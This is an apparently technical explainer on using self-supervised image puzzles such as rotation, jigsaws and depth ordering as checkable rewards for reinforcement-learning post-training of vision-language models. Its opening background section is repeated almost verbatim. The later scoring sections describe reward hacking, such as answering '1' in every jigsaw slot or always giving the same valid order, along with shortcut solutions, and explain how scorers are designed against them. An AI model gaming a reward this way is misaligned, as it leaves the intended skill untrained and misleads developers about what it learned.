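# Self-supervised proxy tasks as verifiable rewards for reinforcement-learning post-training

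## Background: checkable rewards and self-supervised learning

A self-supervised proxy task is a question that a program generates from raw data along with the correct answer, so nobody has to label the data. For example, a program might rotate a photograph by 90 degrees, and the model has to determine the angle. Since 2025, researchers have used such questions to train large AI models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Researchers can generate as many questions as they want from any large collection of photographs, video clips or documents. But hardly anyone needs a model that detects rotated photographs, so rewarding the proxy task helps only if the skill carries over to a target task that people care about, such as reading an X-ray or answering questions about a street scene.

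The method combines a way of training language models, named in 2024, with a family of image puzzles that computer-vision researchers began devising about a decade earlier.

### Rewards that a program can check

Developers train a large language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. All later training is called post-training. The Chinese company DeepSeek describes the usual order in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). The model first goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to imitate given answers, and then through reinforcement learning, in which it writes its own answers and receives a number as a reward for each. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely.

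For ordinary conversation, that number usually comes from a second network, a reward model trained on human comparisons to predict which answers people prefer. For math problems, the reward can be much simpler to compute. If a model is asked for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100, a few lines of code can find the final number in its response, compare it with the correct answer, 5,050, and return 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

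Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. They kept the existing reinforcement-learning set-up, including a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, but replaced the reward model with a verification function that gave 10 points for a correct response and none for an incorrect one. Their training set held 7,473 grade-school word problems, 7,500 harder mathematics problems, and about 15,000 prompts with instructions that a program could check.

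In the 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on the grade-school problems and from 42.0% to 43.7% on the harder set, but the average over all benchmarks rose only from 64.4 to 64.8. In trial runs, models that drifted further from their starting point usually had lower averages. So even where the checker tested the very skill that was wanted, improvement stayed close to what it measured.

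DeepSeek trained its R1 model on a similar principle, using 26,000 mathematics questions and a reward of 1 or 0 depending on whether the answer matched a reference. It used test cases to check the model's code. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct. The range of checkable tasks has since grown, and *What is RLVR?*, a 2026 reference book by Kyars, lists proofs and formal validation among the sources of checkable reward.

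### How GRPO turns rewards into learning

A reward of 1 for a correct answer should change the model a lot if it nearly always fails the problem, and very little if it nearly always solves it. Reinforcement learning therefore needs a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward, to compare each reward with. An older algorithm, PPO, gets this estimate from a separate value model, which is often about as large as the model being trained. DeepSeek's group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the value model. It samples several answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline.

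Suppose the model answers the summing problem four times and gives 5,050, 4,950, 5,000 and 5,100. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. GRPO computes an advantage for each answer:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The mean is 0.25. The squared distance from the mean is 0.5625 for the correct answer and 0.0625 for each of the others. These average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct answer therefore has an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong answer about −0.58. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) divides by the number of answers when computing the standard deviation, as above. Some software divides by one less, which here gives advantages of 1.5 and −0.5. *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice among the factors that affect the estimate, though it changes neither the sign of an advantage nor the order of the answers.

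The update then raises the probability of the tokens in the correct response and lowers that of the tokens in the wrong ones. A clipping rule limits how much one update can change these probabilities. In the basic version, every token in a response gets the same advantage, so the reasoning is rewarded or penalized according to the final number. A response that reaches 5,050 through faulty reasoning gets the same advantage as one that reasons correctly.

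The size of the push depends on how the whole group did:

| Correct answers out of four | Standard deviation | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none in the group | 0 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | none in the group |

Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation biases training toward questions on which nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. For example, a single success among 16 attempts has an advantage of about 3.9.

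When all the rewards in a group are equal, as in the top and bottom rows, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the comparison. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) describes how, on hard questions, most sampled answers score 0 and the group offers little guidance. A model that guesses blindly among four options will get every answer wrong in about 32% of groups of four answers, but in only 1% of groups of 16. With thousands of possible answers, almost every group would be all zeros. A proxy question is useful for this kind of training only while the model gets it right sometimes but not always.

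### Why labels run short

Both mathematics sets described above came with reference answers, but few other fields have such a supply. Rewarding a model for reading medical scans, for example, requires a diagnosis for each scan, and each diagnosis takes the time of someone with years of training. An answer like this from a qualified person is called an expert label. Labels are also hard to get for everyday pictures. *SSL-R1* (Xie, Tonioni and colleagues, 2026) describes manual annotation as very expensive and hard to scale for vision-language models, which take in images or video together with text and answer in text.

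Human labels have problems that more money would not solve. A label is only as reliable as the judgement behind it, and specialists can disagree about the same scan. The available annotators cannot judge some answers at all, and hiring more of them would add opinions without producing a dependable reward. The DeepSeek team argues that human-written solutions often omit the steps in which a solver reflects and checks the work, so fine-tuning a model to imitate them may hold it back.

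Raw data has no such limit on quantity. Xie and colleagues turned 118,000 photographs into 591,000 question-and-answer pairs without using human annotators or another model to supply the answers.

### Self-supervised learning before 2025

The idea behind those pairs is much older than RLVR. Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015), in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, were also motivated by the expense of human annotation. They borrowed an idea from language research, where models learned useful representations of words by predicting nearby words. The prediction was only a "pretext" for learning the representation, which is why older papers call proxy tasks pretext tasks.

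Doersch and colleagues cut two patches from a photograph and trained a neural network to choose which of eight positions the second patch had occupied around the first. They reasoned that this is much easier for a system that recognises the object, since an ear, for example, belongs above an eye. The network chose correctly 38.4% of the time, about as often as people did, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. The researchers then fine-tuned the network to detect objects in a standard benchmark. Although its accuracy on the proxy task was modest, its detection score was substantially higher than that of the same design without the proxy training, at 46.3 compared with 39.8. A comparable network that had first trained on a large set of labelled images scored 54.2.

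They also found that the network solved some puzzles without recognising anything. Camera lenses bend different colours by slightly different amounts, leaving faint fringes that vary across the picture, and the network could infer a patch's position from them. The researchers had to remove colour information to prevent this.

Noroozi and Favaro (2016), in *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations by Solving Jigsaw Puzzles*, cut each image into nine tiles, shuffled them, and trained a network to identify the shuffled order. Nine tiles have 362,880 possible orders, of which the researchers used a fixed list of 1,000. They warned that a self-supervised system may learn representations "suitable to solve the pre-text task, but not the target tasks", and called the solutions that cause this "shortcuts". One shortcut is to match the edges of neighbouring tiles, so they left random gaps between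 tiles. The paper describes freely available labels as "intrinsic reward signals", although the training used no reinforcement learning.

Next, Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis (2018), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations*, turned each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trained a network to identify the rotation. Their detection score of 54.4 was only 2.4 points below the score from training with labels. I think a less well-known result in the same paper is more relevant here.

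## Background: checkable rewards and self-supervised learning

A self-supervised proxy task is a question that a program builds from raw data, without anyone supplying the answer. For example, a program might rotate a photograph by 90 degrees to create the question "How far was this photograph rotated?", with "90 degrees" as the answer. Since 2025, researchers have used such questions to train large AI models by reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Any large collection of photographs, video clips or documents can be turned into a great many questions. But hardly anyone needs a model that detects rotated photographs, so rewarding the proxy task helps only if the skill carries over to the target task, which is the work people want the model to do, such as reading an X-ray or answering questions about a street scene.

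The method applies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a way of training language models that got its name in 2024, to image puzzles that computer-vision researchers began devising nearly a decade earlier.

### Rewards that a program can check

In pre-training, a large language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. All later training is called post-training. DeepSeek's supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) describes the usual order as supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate given answers, followed by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers instead of imitating given ones. Each answer receives a numerical reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

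For ordinary conversation, that number often comes from a second network, a reward model, trained on human comparisons to predict which answers people prefer. For math problems, it can come from a much simpler check. If a model is asked for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100, the correct answer is 5,050. A few lines of code can find the final number in the model's response, compare it with 5,050, and return 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

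In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They kept the existing reinforcement-learning objective, including a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, but replaced the reward model with a verification function. They trained on 7,473 grade-school word problems, 7,500 harder mathematics problems, and about 15,000 prompts with instructions that a program could check. Each response received a reward of 10 if it was correct and 0 otherwise.

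In the 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on the grade-school problems and from 42.0% to 43.7% on the harder set, but the average over all benchmarks rose only from 64.4 to 64.8. In trial runs, models that drifted further from the starting point typically had lower averages. So even when the checked questions tested the same skill that training was meant to improve, the gains stayed close to what the checker measured.

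DeepSeek trained its R1 model on the same principle, using 26,000 mathematics questions and a reward of 1 if the answer matched the reference and 0 if it didn't. The team left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to determine whether they are correct. By 2026, Kyars's reference book *What is RLVR?* included proofs and formal validation among the sources of checkable reward.

### How GRPO turns rewards into learning

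A reward of 1 should change the model more on a problem it nearly always fails than on one it nearly always solves. Reinforcement learning therefore needs a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward, to compare each reward against. PPO, an older algorithm, gets this estimate from a separate value model, usually about as large as the model being trained. DeepSeek's group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the value model. It samples several answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline.

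Suppose the model answers the summing problem four times and gives 5,050, 4,950, 5,000 and 5,100. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. GRPO computes an advantage for each answer:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The mean is 0.25. The squared distance from the mean is 0.5625 for the correct answer and 0.0625 for each wrong answer. These average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct answer therefore has an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong answer about −0.58. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) also divides the sum of squared distances by the number of answers. The other common convention divides by one less than that number, which here gives advantages of 1.5 and −0.5. *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice among the things that affect the estimate, though the choice doesn't change the sign of an advantage or the order of the answers.

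The update then makes the tokens in the correct response more likely and those in the wrong responses less likely. A clipping rule limits how much one update can change these probabilities. In the basic version, every token in a response gets the same advantage, which depends on the final answer. A response that reaches 5,050 through faulty reasoning therefore gets the same advantage as one that reasons correctly.

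The size of the push depends on how the whole group did:

| Correct answers out of four | Standard deviation | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none in the group | 0 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | none in the group |

Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation biases training toward questions on which nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. For example, if only one of 16 attempts succeeds, its advantage is about 3.9.

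When all the rewards in a group are equal, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero. *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) describes this problem on hard questions, where most sampled answers score 0 and the group provides little guidance. A model that guesses blindly among four options will get every answer wrong in about 32% of groups of four, but in only 1% of groups of 16. If it guessed among many thousands of possible answers, almost every group would contain only zeros. A proxy question is useful for this training only while the model sometimes gets it right and sometimes gets it wrong.

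### Why labels run short

All the mathematics problems above came with reference answers, but few other fields have such a supply. Rewarding a model for reading medical scans requires a diagnosis for each scan, and each diagnosis takes the time of someone with years of training. An answer from a qualified person is called an expert label. Reference answers are also scarce for everyday pictures. *SSL-R1* (Xie, Tonioni and colleagues, 2026) describes manual annotation as very expensive and difficult to scale for vision-language models, which take in images or video together with text and answer in text.

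Spending more on human labels would not solve every problem with them. Labels depend on the annotators' judgement, and specialists looking at the same scan can disagree. The available annotators cannot judge some answers at all, and hiring more of them would add opinions without producing a dependable reward. The DeepSeek team argues that fine-tuning on human-written solutions may also hold a model back, because these solutions often omit the steps in which the solver reflects and checks the work.

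Raw data is far easier to get. Xie and colleagues turned 118,000 photographs into 591,000 question-and-answer pairs without taking any answers from people or other models.

### Self-supervised learning before 2025

The idea behind those pairs is much older than RLVR. Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015), in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, were also motivated by the expense of human annotation. They borrowed an idea from language research, where models learned useful representations of words by predicting nearby words. The prediction was only a "pretext" for learning the representation, which is why older papers call proxy tasks pretext tasks.

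Doersch and colleagues cut pairs of patches from photographs and trained a neural network to choose which of eight positions around the first patch the second had occupied. They reasoned that this is much easier for a system that recognises the object. If it recognises a cat, for example, it can place the ear above the eye. The network chose correctly 38.4% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing, and people did about as well as the network. Despite this modest accuracy, the proxy training substantially improved object detection. After fine-tuning, the network scored 46.3 on a standard detection benchmark, compared with 39.8 for the same design without the proxy training and 54.2 for a comparable network first trained on a large set of labelled images.

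They also found that a network could solve some of these puzzles without recognising anything. Camera lenses focus colours slightly differently, which leaves faint fringes that vary across the picture, and the network could use these to work out where a patch had come from. The researchers removed part of the colour information to prevent this.

Noroozi and Favaro (2016), in *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations by Solving Jigsaw Puzzles*, cut each image into nine tiles, shuffled them, and trained a network to identify which arrangement had been used. Of the 362,880 possible arrangements, they used a fixed list of 1,000. They generalised the lens problem, warning that a self-supervised system may learn representations "suitable to solve the pre-text task, but not the target tasks". They used the term "shortcuts" for solutions that cause this. One shortcut is to match the edges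 of neighbouring tiles, so they left random gaps between tiles to prevent it. The paper describes labels that need no human annotation as "intrinsic reward signals", although the training used no reinforcement learning.

The next proxy task was predicting rotation. In *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations*, Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis (2018) turned each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trained a network to identify the angle. Their detection score of 54.4 was only 2.4 points below the score from training with labels. They also took a rotation-trained network with five blocks of layers and trained an object classifier on the output of each block in turn. The classifier was 89.8% accurate with the second block but only 50.4% accurate with the fifth, which is closest to the rotation output. Gidaris and colleagues suppose that the later layers had become specific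 to rotation. If so, a single training run had produced both general visual features and features of little use for other tasks.

Language models, meanwhile, were trained on a similar task, filling in words hidden from a sentence. In vision, contrastive learning replaced the hand-designed tasks. It trains a network to give two altered views of one image similar representations and views of different images dissimilar ones. The thesis *Towards Few-Annotation Learning in Computer Vision* (2023) lists patch position, jigsaws and rotation as early tasks that contrastive methods had overtaken. Researchers also adapted the hidden-word task to images, a step that *Know Your Self-supervised Learning* (2023) calls groundbreaking. Masked autoencoders, for example, hide a large fraction of an image's patches and learn to reconstruct them from the rest.

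This work did not produce a dependable ranking of proxy tasks. *Recent Advancements in Self-Supervised Paradigms for Visual Feature Representation* (2021) reports an earlier finding by Kolesnikov and colleagues that the relative performance of the tasks changed with the network architecture. *Contrasting Contrastive Self-Supervised Representation Learning Pipelines* (2021) found that performance on ImageNet classification, the field's usual benchmark, only weakly predicted performance on several other kinds of visual task.

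### From training features to rewarding answers

In the early image puzzles, researchers used the known answer to compute a loss, a formula that measures how far a network's output is from the correct one. The rotation network assigned a probability to each of four angles. Its loss was the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the true angle, and training adjusted the network's weights directly to reduce it. Researchers then discarded the four-way output, kept the internal features, and trained a new output on them with labels from the target task.

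RLVR rewards a model for its written response. For example, a vision-language model reasons in words about a rotated photograph and finishes with "90 degrees". A scorer, the program that compares the response with the known answer, returns 1 or 0, and GRPO uses that reward to update the model. The model then answers questions from the target task without further training. This is convenient because the target task needs no labelled training set, but it also removes the stage at which target labels were previously used to select the helpful features.

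Researchers began reusing old puzzles as rewards after the success of R1, which one researcher called "quite influential" in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025). Xie and colleagues credit the Jigsaw-R1 project with the first attempt to use jigsaws as rewards. *SSL4RL* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to rotation, patch position and a contrastive task, and described a common recipe in which a corruption function turns each raw item into a question and its answer. *Visual Pre-Training on Unlabeled Images using Reinforcement Learning* (Ghosh and Levine, 2025) also applied reinforcement learning to unlabelled images, but used it to train image features, as the older work had done, rather than to reward written answers.

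### What the scorer verifies

In a proxy task, only the proxy answer is verifiable. For example, a program can rotate a chest X-ray by 90 degrees, ask a model for the angle, and check the answer with certainty, but the reward doesn't depend on whether the patient has pneumonia. By contrast, when a model is asked for the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100, the program directly checks the skill that the developer wants.

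Showing that the training improved diagnosis therefore requires separately measuring diagnostic accuracy before and after training, on scans with established diagnoses. Proxy tasks can remove the need for expert labels during training, but testing still requires them. Transfer is the change in target-task performance caused by proxy training, and it can be negative. The proxy score can also rise without any transfer, either because the model has found a shortcut or because it has learned a real skill that the target task does not use.

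Several other rewards look similar but come from different sources. A learned reward model estimates what people would prefer, which can introduce errors that a recorded rotation angle avoids. An AI judge is a language model that grades another model's answer; Guo and colleagues call such grades biased, noisy and open to manipulation. Invented logic puzzles, which the DeepSeek team included in R1's training, have checkable answers, but they are built from made-up rules and premises, whereas proxy tasks are built from existing photographs, recordings or documents. Rewards computed from the model's own outputs, such as its confidence or its agreement with its most frequent answer, are not checked against an independently known answer.

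## Building and scoring a proxy task

The known answer in a proxy task is a record of what a program did to the raw data. Guo and colleagues describe the program as a corruption function:

c(x) = (x′, y)

Here x is the raw item, x′ is the altered version that the model sees, and y is the correct answer. In a rotation task, for example, x′ is the rotated photograph and y is the angle of rotation. The scorer compares the model's answer, ŷ, with y to set the reward.

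The method works for any data that a program can alter. Guo and colleagues also applied it to graphs, which are networks of linked items, such as research papers linked by citations. In one task, their program hides the descriptions of some items and the model has to restore them. In another, the model sees part of the network and has to determine whether two items are linked.

The wording of the question also matters, because the scorer has to find ŷ in a written response. *Visual Jigsaw Post-Training Improves MLLMs* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) numbers the shuffled tiles of a picture and asks for the tile numbers in the correct order, separated by commas. The prompt includes a sample answer. The model must put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its final answer between another, so a few lines of code can find the list and compare it with y.

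### Types of proxy task

Most proxy tasks use one of five operations. The table gives an example of each, with the chance that a single random guess is right.

| Operation | What the program does | Known answer | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo a transformation | Turns a photograph by one of four angles | The angle | 25% |
| Restore an order | Cuts a photograph into nine tiles and shuffles them | The original order | 0.0003% |
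| Fill a gap | Blanks out part of a photograph and offers four candidates for the missing part | The letter of the right candidate | 25% |
| Match two views | Marks six points on a photograph and on a distorted copy, with the numbers shuffled | The matching numbers | 0.14% |
| Predict what comes next | Cuts a document off partway through | The next word | Depends on the vocabulary |

Each operation has many variants. *Spatial-SSRL* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) mirrors a single tile of a picture, and the model has to identify the tile and whether it was flipped vertically or horizontally. Ordering tasks can use video clips instead of tiles, or points in a room that the model ranks from nearest to farthest. With points, the program shuffles only the labels and leaves the scene unaltered, and the answer comes from distances recorded by a depth camera.

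Yang, Yu and Wei (2026), in *Learning to Group and Order*, combine matching with ordering. Their program mixes the tiles of two photographs, and the model has to separate the two sets and put each in order. They argue that an ordinary jigsaw teaches a model where a tile belongs within a picture but doesn't require it to identify which picture the tile came from.

Designers can also adjust the difficulty. *PuzzleCraft* (Jeddi, Karaimer and colleagues, 2025) lists a setting for each of its three puzzles: the number of tiles in a jigsaw, the number of angles in a rotation task, and how closely the wrong candidates resemble the right one in a fill-the-gap task. More tiles or angles also lower the score expected from random guessing, which affects whether the model gets any reward to learn from.

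### What makes a task sound

The program always has a record of the change it made, but the model can work out that change only if x′ contains enough evidence. A sound task therefore needs a single right answer that can be determined from the altered item. It also needs an exact check that takes little compute, and it should be impossible to solve without the skill the designer wants to train.

A jigsaw made from a landscape photograph can break the requirement for a single answer. If two tiles show only the same blue sky, swapping them leaves the picture looking the same, but the scorer accepts only the recorded order. A model that understands the picture perfectly would give that order half the time. If eight of its 16 answers matched, GRPO with an all-or-nothing reward would give those eight an advantage of +1 and the other eight −1, even though all 16 reconstruct the picture correctly.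 These updates would tend to cancel over many questions, but they add noise and teach the model nothing about the picture. Jeddi and colleagues trained on 82,783 photographs without filtering, so any puzzles like this stayed in their training data.

Rotation has a similar problem with aerial photographs. A picture of fields taken from directly above has no natural "up", so the rotated copy alone doesn't reveal the angle. Guo et al. and Xie et al. avoid this by showing the original next to the rotated copy. The two images together determine the angle, unless the picture looks the same after rotation.

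However, showing the model both the original and the rotated picture also changes the skill the task requires. The 2018 rotation network saw only the rotated picture, so it had to learn something about how people, animals and buildings normally stand. A model that sees both pictures can find the angle by comparing them, even if it recognises nothing in either. Two tasks called "rotation prediction" can therefore train different skills.

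For depth ordering, designers can set a minimum depth gap between the regions or points being compared. Liu and colleagues choose three regions of a picture from a rescaled depth map. Depth must vary by less than 0.15 within each region, and the far side of one region must be more than 0.05 from the near side of the next. Wu and colleagues use six points, each pair at least 40 pixels apart in the picture and more than 0.2 metres apart in depth. They say this is for variety, but it also avoids asking the model to rank two points at almost the same distance.

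Some tasks have more than one right answer, and the scorer has to allow for that. When Yang and colleagues ask a model to sort tiles from two photographs into two groups, the order of the groups doesn't matter, so their scorer scores both ways of matching the groups to the photographs and keeps the higher score. In their depth task, two labelled reference pictures in the question fix the order of the groups, so the scorer uses only that order.

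Many fill-the-gap tasks are multiple choice because the scorer needs an exact check. If a model had to generate the missing part of a photograph, the scorer would have to measure how close the result was to the original, and a plausible result could still differ in every pixel. Most vision-language models also can't produce images. With four candidates, the scorer only has to check whether the model chose the right letter. Exact comparison works less well for next-word questions. If the document continues with "car" and the model answers "vehicle", a sensible answer scores 0.

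The hardest part of building a proxy task is making sure that it requires the intended skill. Liu and colleagues sometimes replace one jigsaw tile with a white square to discourage edge matching. In the video version, Wu and colleagues cut 5% of the frames from each end of every clip, because the last frame of one clip would otherwise look almost identical to the first frame of the next.

Wrong answers in a multiple-choice question need similar care. For their fill-the-gap task, Liu and colleagues make three from the right answer: the missing piece turned by 90 degrees, an enlarged view of its centre, and a wider view that includes its surroundings. They resize all of these to the same dimensions so that a model can't use size to pick the answer. Xie and colleagues instead use three random regions, some of which a model might be able to rule out by colour alone.

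### A jigsaw from image to reward

The method of Wu and colleagues shows how the pieces fit together. Take a photograph 630 pixels wide and 480 pixels high. The program cuts it into a 3×3 grid, giving nine tiles of 210 by 160 pixels, then shuffles them and numbers them from 1 to 9 in their new order. Suppose the tile from the top-left corner is now number 4, the one to its right is number 7, and so on. The program saves the correct answer:

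4, 7, 1, 9, 2, 6, 3, 8, 5

The model sees the nine numbered tiles, reasons about them and answers:

4, 7, 1, 9, 6, 2, 3, 8, 5

The model has swapped tiles 2 and 6 and placed the other seven correctly. An all-or-nothing scorer would give this answer 0, the same score as an answer with every tile in the wrong place.

With nine tiles, such a scorer would almost always return zero at the start of training. There are 9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 362,880 possible orders. Wu and colleagues sample 16 answers to each question. If all 16 were random, about one group in 22,680 (0.004%) would include the right order. All the answers in the remaining groups would score zero, so GRPO would have no differences in score to learn from.

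A long training run wouldn't help much. Wu and colleagues trained for 1,000 steps with a batch size of 256. If that means 256 questions per step, a model that kept guessing would find the right order in about 11 of 256,000 groups.

Smaller puzzles are much easier to hit by luck. A 2×2 jigsaw has 24 orders, and Guo and colleagues sampled five answers to each question. The chance that five random answers include the right one is

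1 − (23/24)⁵ ≈ 19%

so about one group in five would provide some signal. With 16 answers, the figure would be 49%. For six shuffled video clips, which have 720 possible orders, 16 random answers would include the right one about 2% of the time.

A model may do no better than random guessing before proxy training. Xie and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small vision-language model from Alibaba, initially solved 3.16% of 2×2 jigsaws, where chance is 4.17%, and 0.00% of 3×3 jigsaws.

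### Partial credit

Wu and colleagues solve this problem by rewarding answers that are partly right. Their accuracy reward has three cases:

- 1, if the order is exactly right;
- 0.2 × (number of tiles placed correctly ÷ number of tiles), if the answer is a valid order but not the right one;
- 0, if the answer is not a valid order, for example because it repeats a number.

A response that uses the tags correctly gets an additional format reward of 0.2. A response in the wrong format gets 0 for both parts of the reward.

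The answer with two swapped tiles therefore earns 0.2 × 7/9 ≈ 0.16 for accuracy and 0.2 for format, or 0.36 in total. A perfect answer earns 1.2. No valid order scores between these, because if eight of the nine tiles are in place, the ninth must be too.

Partial credit gives the model something to learn from even when it is guessing. In a random ordering of a nine-tile jigsaw, each tile has a 1/9 chance of landing in its correct position, so on average one tile is placed correctly. This average is the same for a jigsaw of any size, because each of n tiles has a 1/n chance of being correct.

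The number of correctly placed tiles varies from one guess to the next, which helps training. About 37% of random orders place no tile correctly, another 37% place one, 18% place two, and 8% place three or more. A group of 16 guesses will almost always contain some that are better than others, and GRPO can reinforce those. At first, many of the better guesses will just be lucky. But if looking at the tiles helps even slightly, answers based on what the model sees will score higher on average, so training can favor them.

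Wu and colleagues report that their model failed to learn the 3×3 task without partial credit. They give no scores for the failed runs, but the arithmetic above predicts the same result. Xie and colleagues also gave credit for each correct position. After training on jigsaws, their 3-billion-parameter model went from solving no 3×3 puzzles to solving 31.16%. A model trained to match six points between two pictures improved from 0.02% to 92.18% on that task. They didn't run the same training with an all-or-nothing reward, so these results alone don't show that partial credit was necessary.

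Guo and colleagues report a result that is hard to reconcile with this account. They also trained on 3×3 jigsaws, with a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, and the trained model improved on a standard benchmark. Yet nine tiles have 362,880 possible orders, so only about one in 72,576 groups of five random answers would contain the right one. They may have used a short list of permitted shuffles, since they describe the answer in one place as the "permutation index". But in their sample question, the model must give the position of all nine tiles. Unless there were far fewer possible answers, it is hard to see how an exact-match reward could have taught the model to solve the puzzles.

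Limiting the number of shuffles, as Noroozi and Favaro did, is an alternative to partial credit. *Learning to Perceive "Where"* (2026) uses a nine-tile jigsaw to evaluate image features, without reinforcement learning, and permits only 1,000 orders, chosen to differ from one another in as many positions as possible. If a reinforcement-learning task used the same list and showed it to the model, 16 random guesses from the list would include the right order about 1.6% of the time, which is still low but hundreds of times better than the 0.004% when every order is allowed.

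Another option is to ask a smaller question about the same puzzle. *Jigsaw-R1* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares "full" questions, which ask for the position of every tile, with "pair" questions, which ask only how two tiles were placed relative to each other. In a 2×2 grid, a pair question has eight options, such as "directly above" or "top-left". Wang and colleagues sample eight answers per question, and eight random guesses would include the right option about 66% of the time. An all-or-nothing reward works well enough at that rate, and they use one for pair questions.

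### Why the scorer rejects invalid orders

Partial credit also creates an opportunity to score without doing the puzzle. Suppose the model answers "1" for every position:

1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1

An answer that lists tile 1 in all nine positions gets exactly one entry right, because tile 1 belongs in one of them. A scorer that only counted matches would therefore give this answer 1/9 for any photograph. A random order of the tiles also averages 1/9, but it scores zero 37% of the time.

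Since the averages are equal, reinforcement learning wouldn't systematically favor the repeated answer over random valid orders, but it would favor it over anything that scores worse, such as lists with a number missing at the end. The bigger danger is that once the model gives the repeated answer every time, all its rewards are equal and provide no signal for changing the answer.

Wu and colleagues say they give invalid orders an accuracy reward of 0 to discourage the trick of answering "1" in every position. Yang and colleagues also give 0 to lists with repeated, missing or out-of-range numbers. Under this rule, answering "1" in every position earns less than an average guess, so training pushes the model away from it.

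A model can pass the check while ignoring the picture. It can always answer "1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9", which is a valid order and places one tile per puzzle correctly on average. If all 16 answers in a group are this one, they get the same reward, and the model again has no differences to learn from.

Jeddi and colleagues deal with this by giving less weight to groups in which the answers are too similar. Their weight for a question is

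w = 4 × d × (1 − d) × √v

where d is the average reward in the group and v measures the variety of the answers on a scale from 0 to 1. For a jigsaw, v is the number of different orders in the group minus one, divided by the number of answers minus one. The weight is highest when the average reward is one half and the answers differ from each other.

Jeddi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a multiple-choice question that has six options, A to F, of which A is correct. One group of eight answers contains A once and B seven times. Another group of eight contains A once and a mixture of all the other options. Both groups have an average reward of 1/8, so a method based only on rewards would weight them equally. For multiple choice, they measure variety by entropy, which is higher when the answers are spread more evenly. Their formula gives the repetitive group a weight of about 0.20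 and the varied group about 0.43.

Tracking variety is also useful in jigsaws because different tile orders can earn the same reward. For example, if two answers each place three tiles correctly, but not the same three, they earn identical rewards even though the model is still trying different arrangements.

### What the discount does under GRPO

The reward formula multiplies the score of an imperfect answer by 0.2, which Wu and colleagues say keeps the model from overvaluing partial matches. However, GRPO cancels this factor in any group with no perfect answer.

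Suppose four answers, all in the correct format, place 0, 1, 1 and 3 tiles correctly. With the discount and the format reward, they score 0.200, 0.222, 0.222 and 0.267. GRPO divides each score's distance from the mean by the standard deviation, and multiplying the accuracy rewards by 0.2 makes both five times smaller. The format reward doesn't affect the advantages here because it adds the same amount to every score and to the mean. The advantages are therefore −1.15, −0.23, −0.23 and 1.61, the same as they would be without the discount.

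The discount matters once a group contains a perfect answer. Suppose four well-formatted answers place 9, 7, 1 and 1 tiles correctly:

| Tiles placed correctly | Advantage without the discount | Advantage with the discount |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.26 | 1.72 |
| 7 | 0.70 | −0.35 |
| 1 | −0.98 | −0.68 |
| 1 | −0.98 | −0.68 |

Without the discount, training reinforces the answer with two swapped tiles almost as if it were a success. The discount makes training reduce that answer's likelihood instead, because its score now falls well below the average, which the perfect answer raises. The model can therefore learn from near misses while they are the best it can do, and training makes them less likely once the model begins to find complete solutions. This seems sensible, although Wu and colleagues don't describe it in these terms.

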